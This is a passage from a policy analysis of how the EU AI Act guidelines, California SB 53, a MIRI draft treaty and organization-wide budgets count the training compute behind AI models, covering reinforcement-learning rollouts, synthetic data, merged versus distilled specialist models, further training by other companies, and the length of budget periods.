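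Company reports also vary in what they count. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists about 53,000 chip-hours for the released model and its earlier checkpoints, including only 763 for reinforcement learning. It excludes discarded runs, retries and the inference used for translation. If the translations became training text, which seems likely for a model focused on Indian languages, a rule that covers synthetic data would count that inference.

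Thomson Reuters published an unusually detailed account of the training it added to Qwen3.5-397B. Chen and colleagues followed the European method of multiplying the number of chips by their running time, rated speed and average utilization, the share of the rated speed the chips reach.

| Work | Chips | Days | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | 128 | 11.8 | 2.5 × 10^23 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 64 | 0.7 | 5 × 10^21 |
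| Reinforcement learning: rollouts and updates | 208, then 224 | 8.4 | 1.8 × 10^23 |
| Reinforcement learning: judge | 32 | 8.4 | 2.6 × 10^22 |
| Total | | | 4.6 × 10^23 |

Reinforcement learning accounts for 44 percent of the total, and the judge for about an eighth of that share. The account lists the judge separately, so a regulator can include or exclude it. But it apparently combines rollouts and updates, so nobody can calculate the total under a rule that excludes rollout generation.

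The total also depends heavily on utilization. Chen and colleagues estimated utilization from the training of a smaller model and, within each stage, applied the same figure to the judge as to the other chips. If utilization were 30 percent throughout, the total would be 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP, less than half their estimate. Their total may well be too high, because they used 85 percent for continued pretraining, about twice what large runs usually reach.

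### The European guidelines

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) cover inference that produces training data. They are not binding, but set out how the Commission intends to enforce the AI Act. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews the main compute thresholds and states that none of them covers inference, which is right about inference for customers but not about inference that produces training data.

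Under the guidelines, a provider checking whether its model exceeds 10^25 FLOP should generally count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. This includes compute used to generate non-public synthetic data, even data the provider discards. In the Commission's example, a provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count the compute for all 100. For a model below the systemic-risk level, the provider counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the weights. The reinforcement learning in the running example therefore comes to 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP under the first definition and 1.5 × 10^24 under the second.

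The Commission's instructions for estimating compute do not use the word "rollout". Rollouts are most naturally read as synthetic data, since a model generates them and then trains on them. Even if they are not, the general rule about capabilities should cover them. A provider could still undercount in good faith, because the 6ND formula, one of the two methods the guidelines suggest, leaves out the compute used to generate rollouts unless the provider adds it separately.

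Several other points are open to interpretation:

- Providers need not count the compute used to train reward models, which score answers. The guidelines do not mention the compute used to run them. Scoring directly affects what the model learns, so the general rule suggests including it, as Thomson Reuters did.
- Providers may leave out failed experiments in generating synthetic data if they discard the results. A batch of rollouts in which the model solved nothing could count as a failed experiment or as ordinary discarded data.
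- Providers need not count the generation of synthetic data that is publicly accessible. If that covers rollouts, a developer who published all of them could subtract 2 × 10^24 FLOP in the running example.

The last exemption can leave out a lot of compute. Before its reinforcement learning, INTELLECT-3 trained on about 217 billion tokens of published data, much of it reasoning generated by DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 uses 37 billion parameters per token, so generating 217 billion tokens with it would take about 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP. Training INTELLECT-3 on them once takes about the same amount. The Commission's reason for the exemption is that such data may be indistinguishable from other public data. That makes sense for text a developer finds online, but not for rollouts it generated itself.

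### Which rollouts to count

Suppose a law counts the compute for a model's pretraining and reinforcement learning together and sets the limit at 10^25 FLOP. The developer in the running example stops after the first of the three stages, at 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and moves on to reinforcement learning. Whether the model exceeds the limit then depends on the counting rule.

| What the rule counts | Reinforcement learning (FLOP) | Including the base model (FLOP) |
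|---|---|---|
| Updates only | 1.5 × 10^24 | 9.5 × 10^24 |
| Updates and the rollouts kept | 2.0 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| Updates and all rollouts | 3.5 × 10^24 | 1.15 × 10^25 |
| The same, plus a judge of equal size that reads every rollout | 5.5 × 10^24 | 1.35 × 10^25 |

Counting only the rollouts kept is convenient because the developer has to store them anyway, but it leaves out the search for useful rollouts, which can take most of the compute. It is also unclear which rollouts count as "used", because even a wrong answer lowers the average score for its problem and so affects how strongly the model learns from the right answers.

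Counting every rollout generated for training avoids these problems and is the better rule for a limit on a model. The count should include rollouts that arrive too late, fail a check or break off halfway. It should also include scoring, partly because scoring is hard to separate from generation. For example, *Experience-Handoff Reinforcement Learning for Recursive Self-Improvement* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) used up to four of the eight attempts at each task to test notes that the model had written for itself, and also trained the model on those attempts.

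It is hard to prove how much a developer generated. Prime Intellect's validators can check a rollout up to 100 times faster than a machine can write it, because the model can process the finished text all at once. The check shows that submitted rollouts came from the right model, which protects the developer from cheating volunteers. It cannot reveal rollouts that a machine generated but never submitted, so a regulator would need records from the generating machines to count those.

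A rule could avoid this problem by counting everything a developer's machines generate, for whatever purpose. Developers would find it hard to evade this rule by relabeling rollouts as customer service, which is a concern because the same system can do both. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one piece of software that answers customers, runs tests and generates rollouts. But a regulator could learn little about any particular model from the total. If customers of the 200-billion-parameter model generated a trillion tokens a day, the count would reach 10^25 FLOP in 25 days without any further training. Such a count makes more sense for a budget covering a whole organization. Under a limit on a model, it could serve as a check, since declared rollouts and customer use should together account for what the machines generated.

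### Purchased rollouts and user conversations

A developer can rent another company's chips to generate rollouts with its own model, or it can buy finished rollouts that someone else's model wrote. Cursor did the first for Composer 2, and the compute used clearly belongs in that model's total, whoever owns the chips. The European guidelines seem to cover the second case too, because they refer to non-public synthetic data without requiring that the provider generated it. But the buyer may not know how large the seller's model was or how many rollouts the seller threw away. A workable rule would require sellers to supply these figures and set a cautious default for when they don't. If ten developers buy the same rollouts, the compute should count toward all ten models, but only once toward any industry total.

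User conversations are harder to classify, because the developer may not decide to train on them until months later. Suppose customers generate 10 trillion tokens with the 200-billion-parameter model, which takes 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and the developer later selects 1 percent of the conversations for training. Counting only the selected conversations adds 4 × 10^22 FLOP. If the rest are "discarded data" in the Commission's sense, the developer has to add the full 4 × 10^24 FLOP, most of which it would have used to serve customers anyway.

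It seems fairer to count a conversation when the developer selects it for training, and to count unselected text only if the developer generated it for that purpose. A developer could abuse this rule by running its own tasks through a customer product and keeping the best results. To prevent that, the rule would have to treat tasks from the developer, its affiliates and its contractors as rollouts from the start, even if they arrive through the same interface as customers' requests.

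## How existing laws add up the compute behind one model

The compute limits now in force in the European Union and California apply to the total compute used for a model, regardless of how many training jobs it took. The rules differ on which earlier models' compute counts toward that total. The sharpest difference is within the EU rules, which require a developer to count the compute used to build specialist models that it merges, but not those that it distills.

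### The European count

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if the cumulative compute used to train it exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Act's only examples of what counts toward that total are pretraining, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 give the details.

The European Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with the large pretraining run. It counts all later development by the provider, or on the provider's behalf, as part of the same model, even after release. The three stages in the running example therefore add up to 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, whatever the developer calls them.

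The provider has to estimate the total before the large pretraining run begins, and must notify the Commission within two weeks if the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A provider that planned all three stages would have to notify the Commission around the start of the first, but one that decided on more training later would have to keep a running total, which passes the limit about eight days into the second stage.

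Compute used to train one model also counts together wherever the machines are. If several organizations build a model for a consortium, the coordinator is usually the provider, though the Commission would decide case by case. This approach would be harder to apply to an open network with no clear coordinator.

A provider who merges or averages weights, or starts from existing ones, must include the compute used to train those weights in the new model's total. In the earlier example with a shared base and four branches, adding up the full history of every branch would count the base four times and give 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The guidelines do not address this repeated counting. The sensible reading is to count the base once, which gives 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, though the model exceeds the limit either way.

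Providers may estimate compute by any method they judge accurate to within 30 percent of the figure they report. A provider who reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may have used up to 1.17 × 10^25. Providers must document their assumptions, and this margin does not entitle them to subtract 30 percent from a total they know. But the margin makes the limit less exact than it looks, and a developer who sizes a model to finish just below the limit may never have to notify.

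Besides the exclusions for reward models and public synthetic data described earlier, the Commission leaves out:

- the training of parent models (the teachers) used in distillation
- evaluations and other tests that do not improve the model
- research that improves the model only through what people learn from it, such as test runs to find a better training method
- recomputation, in which the training software recalculates intermediate results to save memory.

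The research exclusion is a limited loophole. If a developer called the first stage of a model's training an experiment but started the next stage from the resulting checkpoint, the first stage's compute would still count under the rule on existing weights.

Legislators did not change the Act's articles on classifying general-purpose models and notifying the Commission when they amended it in 2026. The amendments in the European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026) go straight from Article 50 to Article 56. The Commission can adjust the threshold itself. In February it listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later it had still not committed to an update, Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*,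 although experts and EU governments had urged one and tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months.

The guidelines are only the Commission's reading of the Act, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret it differently. The European Parliament reports that, as of October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested technical standards for general-purpose models.

### Merged and distilled specialists

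In the four-branch example, each branch plus the base already exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A harder case for the rules is a developer who trains ten specialists from the same base, using 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP for each. The total is still 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, but each specialist plus the base comes to only 9.6 × 10^24, just under 10^25. Ten is realistic, since DeepSeek used more than ten teachers for one model. The developer can then merge the specialists or distill them into a fresh copy of the base.

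| Compute (FLOP) | Merged model | Distilled model |
|---|---|---|
| Shared base | 8 × 10^24 | 8 × 10^24 |
| Ten specialists | 1.6 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^25, not counted |
| Combining them | negligible | 2 × 10^23 |
| Total performed | 2.4 × 10^25 | 2.42 × 10^25 |
| Total under the guidelines | 2.4 × 10^25 | 8.2 × 10^24 |

The developer does almost the same computing whether it combines the specialists by merging or by distillation, but apparently has to notify the Commission only if it merges them. This is a serious gap because several large developers now prefer distillation.

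The student probably stays below the limit even under the lifecycle rule. A regulator could argue otherwise, because the guidelines assign everything a provider develops after the large pretraining run to the same model, and they mention distillation as one of the techniques that blur the line between models. All ten specialists come from the same pretraining run as the student, so on this argument their compute would belong in the total. However, the exclusion for parent models applies "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model", which seems to rule the argument out, since a specific exclusion normally prevails over a general description.

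The Commission's draft guidelines counted teacher models, according to *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025). The final guidelines leave them out without giving a reason.

The EU AI Act can also cover a strong distilled model in ways that don't depend on the compute limit, which only creates a presumption. A model whose capabilities match those of the most advanced models is a systemic-risk model however much compute it used, and the Commission can also designate a model as one. But a provider's duty to notify the Commission currently depends on compute, or on having modified a model that already poses systemic risk, so the Commission would have to find the distilled model without the provider's help. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports, citing an internal document, that the Commission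 has also given less priority to the criteria for designating models.

Specialists that exceed 10^25 FLOP on their own, as in the four-branch example, may fall under the Act even if the developer never releases them. The guidelines treat a model as placed on the market if the developer uses it in internal processes that are essential to a product or service the developer provides to others. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, likewise warns companies not to assume that models kept in-house are out of scope. Teaching a commercial model could well be an essential internal process. The developer would then have duties for the specialists, but their compute would still not count toward the student model's total.

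### Further training by another company

Different rules apply if an unrelated company continues the training. The European Commission considers that company the provider of a new model only if its changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the additional training must use more than a third of the compute used for the original model. The Commission chose a relative threshold because training a larger model on the same amount of text takes more compute.

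If a company cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, its limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP if that model poses systemic risk. Otherwise, the limit is a third of 10^23 FLOP, the level above which the Commission generally regards a model as general-purpose. Oddly, the lower limit can make a company a provider even if it used less than a third of the original compute. For example, Thomson Reuters estimated that it used 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP to train Qwen3.5-397B further. If Alibaba used more than 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP for the original, that is less than a third, and Thomson Reuters is not a provider. But if nobody could estimate Alibaba's figure and the original did not pose systemic risk, the limit would be 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, and the continued pretraining alone would be more than seven times that.

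The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that companies that modify a model become providers only in exceptional circumstances. Cursor's Composer 2.5 is clearly one of the exceptions, because Cursor's additional training used more than five times as much compute as training the original checkpoint.

The guidelines do not specify outright whether a company that becomes a provider by modifying a model must also count the original developer's compute. Suppose company A trains and publishes a model using 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and company B trains it further with another 8 × 10^24. B has passed the one-third mark, so it becomes a provider. If B must count A's compute, its model totals 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP and is presumed to pose systemic risk; otherwise, the model stays below the limit.

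The text favors counting the original model's compute toward B's total. The rule on existing weights has no exception for weights that someone else trained, and it describes starting a new job from a published checkpoint. This reading is compatible with another passage, which says that if the original model posed systemic risk, a provider's modified version does too. That passage might seem unnecessary if the compute always carried over, but it is still needed for changes to models below 10^25 FLOP, which the Commission can designate as posing systemic risk. A third passage limits a modifier's ordinary documentation to its own changes, but this doesn't reduce the compute B has to count.

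If B adds only 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, just under a third, it is presumably not a provider. The modified model took 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP in total to train, but A is responsible only for its own work and B has no duties as a provider. If three unrelated companies in a row each added just under a third of the compute already used to train the model they received, the total would grow from 8 × 10^24 to about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP. The Commission could still step in, because the one-third figure is only an indication of a significant change. If A had arranged the whole chain, the later training would be work on A's behalf and would count toward A's model.

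It is also unclear whether a company that modifies the same model several times must add up the compute used for each change. The 15 percent rule that Pistillo and Villalobos propose resolves this by counting several fine-tuning jobs together, and the Commission could easily do the same.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 counts the original training run toward its threshold of 10^26 operations, along with any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications that the developer applies to a preceding foundation model. The provision does not name continued pretraining, but a second stage as large as the first is surely a material modification. It also does not mention location, so a developer that trains a model at three sites has to add up the compute from all three.

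The law does not mention merging. A regulator could argue that the merged model is a modified version of the base, and that the compute for the modification includes the training of all ten specialists. The developer could reply that it made ten separate models, all below the limit, and that averaging them took almost no compute. The developer has the better argument with distillation, because the student's own training history contains only the base and a short final stage.

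Training by several companies is another weak point. SB 53 defines a frontier developer partly by the compute that the developer itself has used or intends to use. A company that doubled the compute behind someone else's model could concede that the result is above 10^26 operations and still argue that it had not used that much itself. (The law's heavier duties also depend on a revenue test, which includes affiliates.)

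SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, took a simpler approach to later training. Casper and colleagues describe its second threshold, which would have applied to further development of a model that was already covered. Applying a fixed second threshold does not require knowing how much compute the original developer used, but the threshold is the same for small and large models.

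The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model, if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. Lawmakers later brought the act closer to California's. A distillation clause like that is useful when a developer copies one very large model into a smaller one, but it would miss a model distilled from ten specialists that are each below the limit, because none of the teachers is a frontier model.

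Illinois's SB 315 is similar to the California law. The California results below apply to New York and Illinois only where those states' definitions match California's, and a difference of a few words about merging or distillation could change the results.

### The MIRI draft treaty

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues limits the compute used in each training run, and a second, lower limit on later runs largely prevents developers from evading the first by training a model in stages. A first run may use up to 10^24 FLOP, but later runs on the same model may use only 10^23 each. A developer who stopped just short of the first limit would need at least 15 more runs to reach 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Any of these runs that used more than 10^22 FLOP would also need advance approval, which would give inspectors a chance to ask what model it started from. The treaty's broad definition of a run might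 also allow inspectors to treat the whole series as one run.

### The examples under each rule

The running example is below California's limit and far above the treaty's. To test the counting rules rather than the size of the limits, the table multiplies each job's compute by ten for California and divides it by ten for the treaty. Each piece then has the same ratio to the main limit as it does in Europe.

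| Example | EU guidelines | California SB 53 | MIRI draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three stages, one developer | Caught | Caught | Caught: stages two and three exceed 10^23 |
| Three sites training one model, one developer | Caught | Caught | Caught, as a single run |
| Ten specialists, merged | Caught | Unclear | Caught: each specialist exceeds 10^23 |
| Ten specialists, distilled into one student | Probably missed | Probably missed | Caught, through the specialists |
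| Three stages by three unrelated companies | Caught, if earlier compute carries over | Unclear | Caught: stages two and three exceed 10^23 |

The treaty does best because its limit for later runs is a tenth of its main limit, not because it has a better way of adding up compute. The specialists are therefore illegal before anyone combines them. In an ordinary law, such a low limit on further training would heavily burden the many companies that legitimately adapt existing models. It suits the treaty because the treaty's purpose is to stop this kind of progress.

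### The principles of Casper, Bailey and Schreier

Casper and colleagues set out to design a count that developers cannot easily game. They propose seven principles:

1. Count all the compute and technical costs that a developer spends on the way to the final system.
2. Leave out open resources that the developer obtained for free.
3. Leave out work that only reduces risks to society and does not make the model more capable.
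4. Accept reasonable estimates where exact figures are not available.
5. Require an itemized report that an auditor can check.
6. Set separate thresholds for cost and compute, either of which is enough to trigger the rules.
7. Update the thresholds and the accounting standards regularly.

The first principle counts the compute used to train teacher models, which brings the distilled model in the example to 2.42 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly more than the merged one. Casper and colleagues regard distillation as the most important loophole to close. They give the example of DeepSeek-V3, which its developer trained partly on the outputs of the stronger DeepSeek-R1. The widely quoted $6 million budget for V3 leaves out the cost of training R1.

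They would also count recomputation, because the chips perform it. Repeating the whole forward pass adds 2 operations per parameter per token to the usual 6, which would raise the running example from 2.4 × 10^25 to 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP. This makes the count easier to check against chip activity but less useful as a measure of capability, since a developer who recomputes to save memory would reach the limit sooner with the same model.

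The Commission counts the compute used to train existing weights even if they are public, while Casper and colleagues exempt public weights because records of how they were made are often poor and because anyone can use them anyway. A developer could exploit this exemption by publishing a half-trained model and then continuing to train it, so they suggest that regulators might still count anything the developer itself released openly within, for example, six months before development of the new model began. They also treat companies in a formal partnership as one developer, so that partners could not stay under a limit by passing open checkpoints back and forth.

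In the running example, a developer could get around the six-month rule by publishing the checkpoint after each of the first two stages and waiting a little over six months each time before continuing. No stage would count toward the next, and the model would be ready after about 15 months, within the 18 months that Seferis and Fist assume a developer is willing to take. However, the developer's competitors would get both checkpoints for free. A longer period would make the maneuver less attractive, and the Commission's rule prevents it.

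The exemption for safety work carries a different risk, since it gives developers a reason to describe ordinary training as safety work. The Commission leaves out evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), but counts all compute that updates the weights, including training a model to refuse dangerous requests. Casper and colleagues would exempt such training if it does not improve the model's capabilities, which avoids penalizing developers for making models safer. The researchers would require a justification that an auditor can check.

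Separate cost thresholds are most useful when a developer buys data. A company that trains on answers from another company's model may not know how much compute the seller used, but it knows what it paid. By contrast, text written by people may cost a great deal without requiring any compute.

### The case for a narrower count

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, published a brief on measuring compute in 2024. According to Casper and colleagues, the brief leaves out open resources and allows estimates, as they do, but does not count the compute used to train teacher models. The Commission's final guidelines do not count it either. Casper and colleagues object to several practices in the brief and the Commission's draft, including counting only the final training run from start to finish and leaving out branches of training that the developer abandoned.

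There are good reasons not to count all upstream compute. A compute limit is meant to identify models that may be very capable, and the compute used to train a teacher model can be a poor guide to its student's capability. If a developer used its 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP model to train a small model that sorts email, a full upstream count would put the small model above the European limit too. A developer with one large teacher and 20 small students would have 21 models above the limit. Research poses a similar problem, because one discovery can improve every model a company makes afterward, and there is no obvious rule for assigning the research compute to any one of them.

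Casper and colleagues acknowledge that detailed accounting also takes work and can put sensitive information at risk. Developers may be unable to trace the origin of text they find online, so the Commission exempts public synthetic data.

These arguments are much weaker for specialists that a developer trained itself. The developer knows which models it used as teachers and how long it trained them, and it made them to build the final model. A rule could count a teacher's training whenever the same developer trained the teacher and the student from a common checkpoint. That rule would count the ten specialists in the example without affecting the small email model, provided the developer trained that model from scratch. To avoid the rule, the developer would have to pretrain a separate base for the student. In the example, this would take another 8 × 10^24 FLOP, increasing the compute for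 the whole effort by a third.

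## Budgets for a whole organization over a period of time

To count compute per model, a regulator must decide which earlier models and jobs belong to each model. It can avoid that decision by adding up everything an organization computes over a set period, whatever the organization calls the jobs. The ten distilled specialists that the European guidelines probably miss would then count in full. But the total is a poor guide to the compute behind any one model. A company that trains 30 unrelated models with 8 × 10^23 FLOP each has the same total as the developer in the running example, 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, but none of its models comes near the European limit.

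### What a budget has to specify

An organization-wide budget can prohibit an organization from exceeding a fixed total, or it can set a level above which the organization has to report or take on other duties. Both kinds of rule have to specify four things.

| Choice | Options | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Work that counts | All compute, or only training | Customer use can dwarf training; a training-only count invites relabeling |
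| Period | A fixed year, or a rolling window such as the latest 12 months | An effort can straddle two fixed years; a rolling window needs more detailed records |
| Quantity | Total FLOP, or maximum speed in FLOP per second | A total allows short bursts on many chips; a speed limit allows any total, given enough time |
| Organization | One company, or also its affiliates and contractors | One company can move jobs to another; a wider group is harder to identify |

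A budget of 10^25 FLOP a year is an average of 3.2 × 10^17 FLOP per second, or about 800 H100 chips at 40 percent of their rated speed. Inspectors can check a limit on computing speed by counting chips, without reading logs. But a developer that rents 7,000 chips for 41 days would break a limit of 800 chips while staying within the yearly total. The running example would take about 2.4 years on 800 chips. The MIRI draft treaty limits the speed of each cluster, so a developer can raise its total speed by adding clusters. A limit on the organization's combined speed would prevent that.

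Of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, five include reports on compute use, while only two include restrictions on the speed or numerical precision of chips.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped most countries' AI chip imports at the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s through 2027, with exceptions for close allies, small orders and approved companies. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. At 40 percent of their rated speed, 50,000 H100s perform about 6 × 10^26 FLOP a year, so a country at its limit could have passed California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP in two months.

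### How long the period should be

The period should be at least as long as the efforts it is meant to cover. Developers have an economic reason not to train for very long, because a run that starts later can use better chips, better methods and a larger budget. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, derived a formula for the best length. Suppose a developer with a fixed budget wants as much compute as possible by a certain date, and the computing power a dollar buys grows at a rate g. A run that starts L years before that date gets an amount of compute proportional to

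L · e^(−gL)

A longer run has more time but starts on older chips. The amount is greatest when L = 1/g. Better software and growing investment reward waiting in the same way, so their growth rates are added:

T = 1/(gH + gS + gI)

T is the longest useful training time in years, and the three rates are for hardware, software and investment. Each rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly multiple. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* uses recent multiples of 1.37, 3 and 3.5:

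T = 1/(0.31 + 1.10 + 1.25) = 0.38 years, or 4.5 months.

Under a treaty like MIRI's, the paper assumes that progress slows to multiples of 1.06, 1.5 and 1.03:

T = 1/(0.058 + 0.405 + 0.030) = 2.03 years, or about 740 days.

The result depends heavily on whether a developer can add chips during the run. If it can, growing investment is a weaker reason to wait. In May 2026 Sevilla and colleagues added a case in which the developer keeps buying chips but cannot change its training method. The second row of the table applies that case's equation to the recent growth rates. A later estimate from Epoch AI leaves out investment growth.

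| Assumptions | Hardware | Software | Investment | Longest useful run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent growth, all chips bought at the start | 1.37 | 3 | 3.5 | 4.5 months |
| Recent growth, chips added during the run | 1.37 | 3 | 3.5 | 6.3 months |
| Epoch AI's later estimate | 1.35 | 3 | left out | 8.6 months |
| Restrictive treaty | 1.06 | 1.5 | 1.03 | 24 months |

Epoch AI's estimate ranges from 6.1 to 14.2 months. It also found that training times for the largest language models had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and expected them to reach nine months around 2027.

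A regulator should not simply use T as the length of the period, because a developer loses fairly little by running somewhat longer. By the same formula, a run of length L achieves (L/T) · e^(1 − L/T) of the best possible result. A run twice as long as T (9 months if T is 4.5 months) loses 26 percent, and one four times as long (18 months) loses 80 percent. T also describes a single run, while a whole effort may include specialists, reinforcement learning and distillation. Sevilla and colleagues do not expect the formula to hold for rented chips, since a developer that rents can wait and then train very briefly on a large number of them, but such short runs fit into any reasonable period.

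How long a determined evader would persist is therefore a better guide to the window's length. Seferis and Fist's figure of 18 months is four times the lowest estimate of T, and a rolling window at least that long would cover the evader's whole effort. Under the treaty, four times T would be about eight years, and a running total that never resets would be simpler than a window of that length.

The New York State Legislature used a running total in its 2025 version of the RAISE Act, which covered developers that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent over $100 million in total on compute for training such models. A running total works well for deciding who has to report, but a ban based on one would eventually stop any developer that kept training models, however slowly.

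### Fixed years and rolling windows

Suppose a law allows each organization 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP of training per calendar year, half of what the running example needs. The developer starts its 100-day run on November 12. By December 31 it has used the whole budget for that year. A new budget begins the next day, so the developer can continue without a pause and finish on February 19.

With a rolling window of 12 months, the developer would have to stop after 50 days. It could resume a year after the start, when the first day's compute dropped out of the window, and would finish after about 415 days, which is still less than 18 months. A rolling window of 18 months would delay the finish to about 600 days.

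Rolling windows require dated records, but companies' accounts and audits usually follow fixed years. A practical compromise is to add up whole quarters and repeat the check every quarter. An 18-month effort can fall across seven quarters, so a window of seven quarters would always contain it.

### Compute used to serve customers

A budget for all compute has a more serious problem. If customers of the 200-billion-parameter model use a trillion tokens a day, at 4 × 10^11 FLOP each, a year of service takes

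(4 × 10^11) × 10^12 × 365 ≈ 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

That is about 15 times the hypothetical training limit of 10^25 and six times the compute used to train the model. The sixfold ratio is in line with an estimate, cited in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, that the compute for running a model over its lifetime is generally within a factor of ten of its training compute.

To let the developer train this model and serve it for a year, the budget would have to be about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP. A developer without customers could use the entire budget to train one model with seven times as much training compute as this one. The developer in the example could also train a second model of the same size if customer use fell by one-sixth.

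Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* points out that a company's training runs can grow faster than its total stock of compute if it gives training a larger share. It estimates that leading developers could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year this way for another one to two years. A fixed budget would also become outdated quickly. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in November 2026 that compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, and the capacity to run AI agents 4.6-fold.

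A strict budget therefore has to separate training from customer use. *Governing Through the Cloud* concludes that cloud companies could probably distinguish large-scale training from inference, and measure the compute each uses, from billing records and basic technical data. But generating rollouts is inference, so sorting jobs this way would leave much of reinforcement learning out of the training budget. The rule has to classify jobs by what their output is for. Rollouts and other synthetic training data belong in the training budget, while text for outside customers can stay out of it. Work that a developer's own AI agents do for its researchers falls in between, and the rule should assign it explicitly.

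With good records, a regulator could check the division by subtracting documented customer use from the total computation on the developer's machines. If the figure for customer use is accurate to within 5 percent, the uncertainty in the example is 7 × 10^24 FLOP. With the 30 percent margin that the European Commission allows for training estimates, it would be 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly twice the training effort. An undeclared job of 10^25 FLOP would show up only if the error were below about 7 percent.

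### Customer totals at cloud companies

A customer's total compute use at a cloud company can rule out large training runs there, even without a breakdown by workload, because no single run can exceed the total. At full rated speed, about 320 H100s perform 10^25 FLOP in a year with 16-bit numbers. H100s work twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so 160 could do the same. A cloud company could therefore rule out a run of that size for any customer that rented fewer than 160 H100s over the year, without examining its jobs. A higher total doesn't prove that a large training run took place, because the customer may only be running a chatbot, but it gives the regulator a reason to ask.

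The bound applies to one cloud company and one period. In the running example, a developer could run one stage at each of three companies, and each would see only 8 × 10^24 FLOP. If all cloud companies reported their customers' totals to the same agency, it could add them up without competitors sharing data. The agency would also need to know which customers belong to the same organization. *Governing Through the Cloud* says that an AI company with its own data centers should not escape the rules by calling its use internal, so that use must also count toward the total.

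### Regulating developers instead of models

A budget limits or measures an organization's computing, but some writers would go further and attach most legal duties to the organization itself. Ball and Ramakrishnan make the most detailed case for this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). Their sample law would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to do so in the current one. They also suggest tests based on compute spending alone, or on spending combined with a model's training compute.

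Part of their argument is that training compute has become a worse proxy for ability. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, outperformed many leading models in programming and mathematics but almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. They also expect more questions about which compute to count. Besides synthetic data and failed experiments, lawmakers may have to decide whether to count the compute used to run a model that keeps learning after release, or the compute used for a model that discovers a better design for the next one, and states may decide differently.

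Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe risks that no per-model count covers. A company might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, fail to notice a saboteur among its staff, or run hundreds of small models together as one powerful system. Under their approach, a covered developer could report at regular intervals on new abilities in any of its systems, without anyone having to decide when a modified model becomes a new one. Testing several nearly identical models separately may also be redundant, which Casper and colleagues give as a reason to regulate developers or families of models.

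These are good reasons to regulate a company's security and management as a whole, but they are less convincing for abandoning compute counts, because spending also has to be defined. A developer might treat a chip purchase as an immediate expense or spread it over several years. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House, would count development spending however the company books it. According to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, the bill would also require large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports.

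A high spending test also misses small, focused developers. The example training run takes 16.8 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2.50 per chip-hour, it would cost $42 million, far below $1 billion. The European limit would cover the model, but the sample law might not cover its developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge more broadly that if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, regulating the largest developers would still be necessary but might not be enough. They say they have no very good answer to this problem.

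They are more confident about developers that split their spending among shell companies. Courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, such as tests of common control, and so few companies work at the frontier that an attempt to split one up would be obvious. That is plausible for today's largest developers, but less reassuring for a new developer that first appears as three unfamiliar companies.

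Other proposals differ over which test to use. In a16z's *To help AI startups compete, use revenue-based thresholds*, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz prefers a revenue test because it expects tests based on compute or training costs to burden small companies. The firm invests in such companies, so it has an interest in the outcome. *More on SB 53* points out that California's revenue test counts all of a company's revenue, not just its AI revenue. A retailer with a small AI team could therefore meet the test more easily than a well-funded laboratory with few sales. The Center for Data Innovation would keep the focus on models and update the definition as models become more capable and efficient. Lawfare describes a self-regulatory body whose rules would bind all frontier developers, which the US executive branch was considering in 2026.

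### Revenue tests and affiliates in state laws

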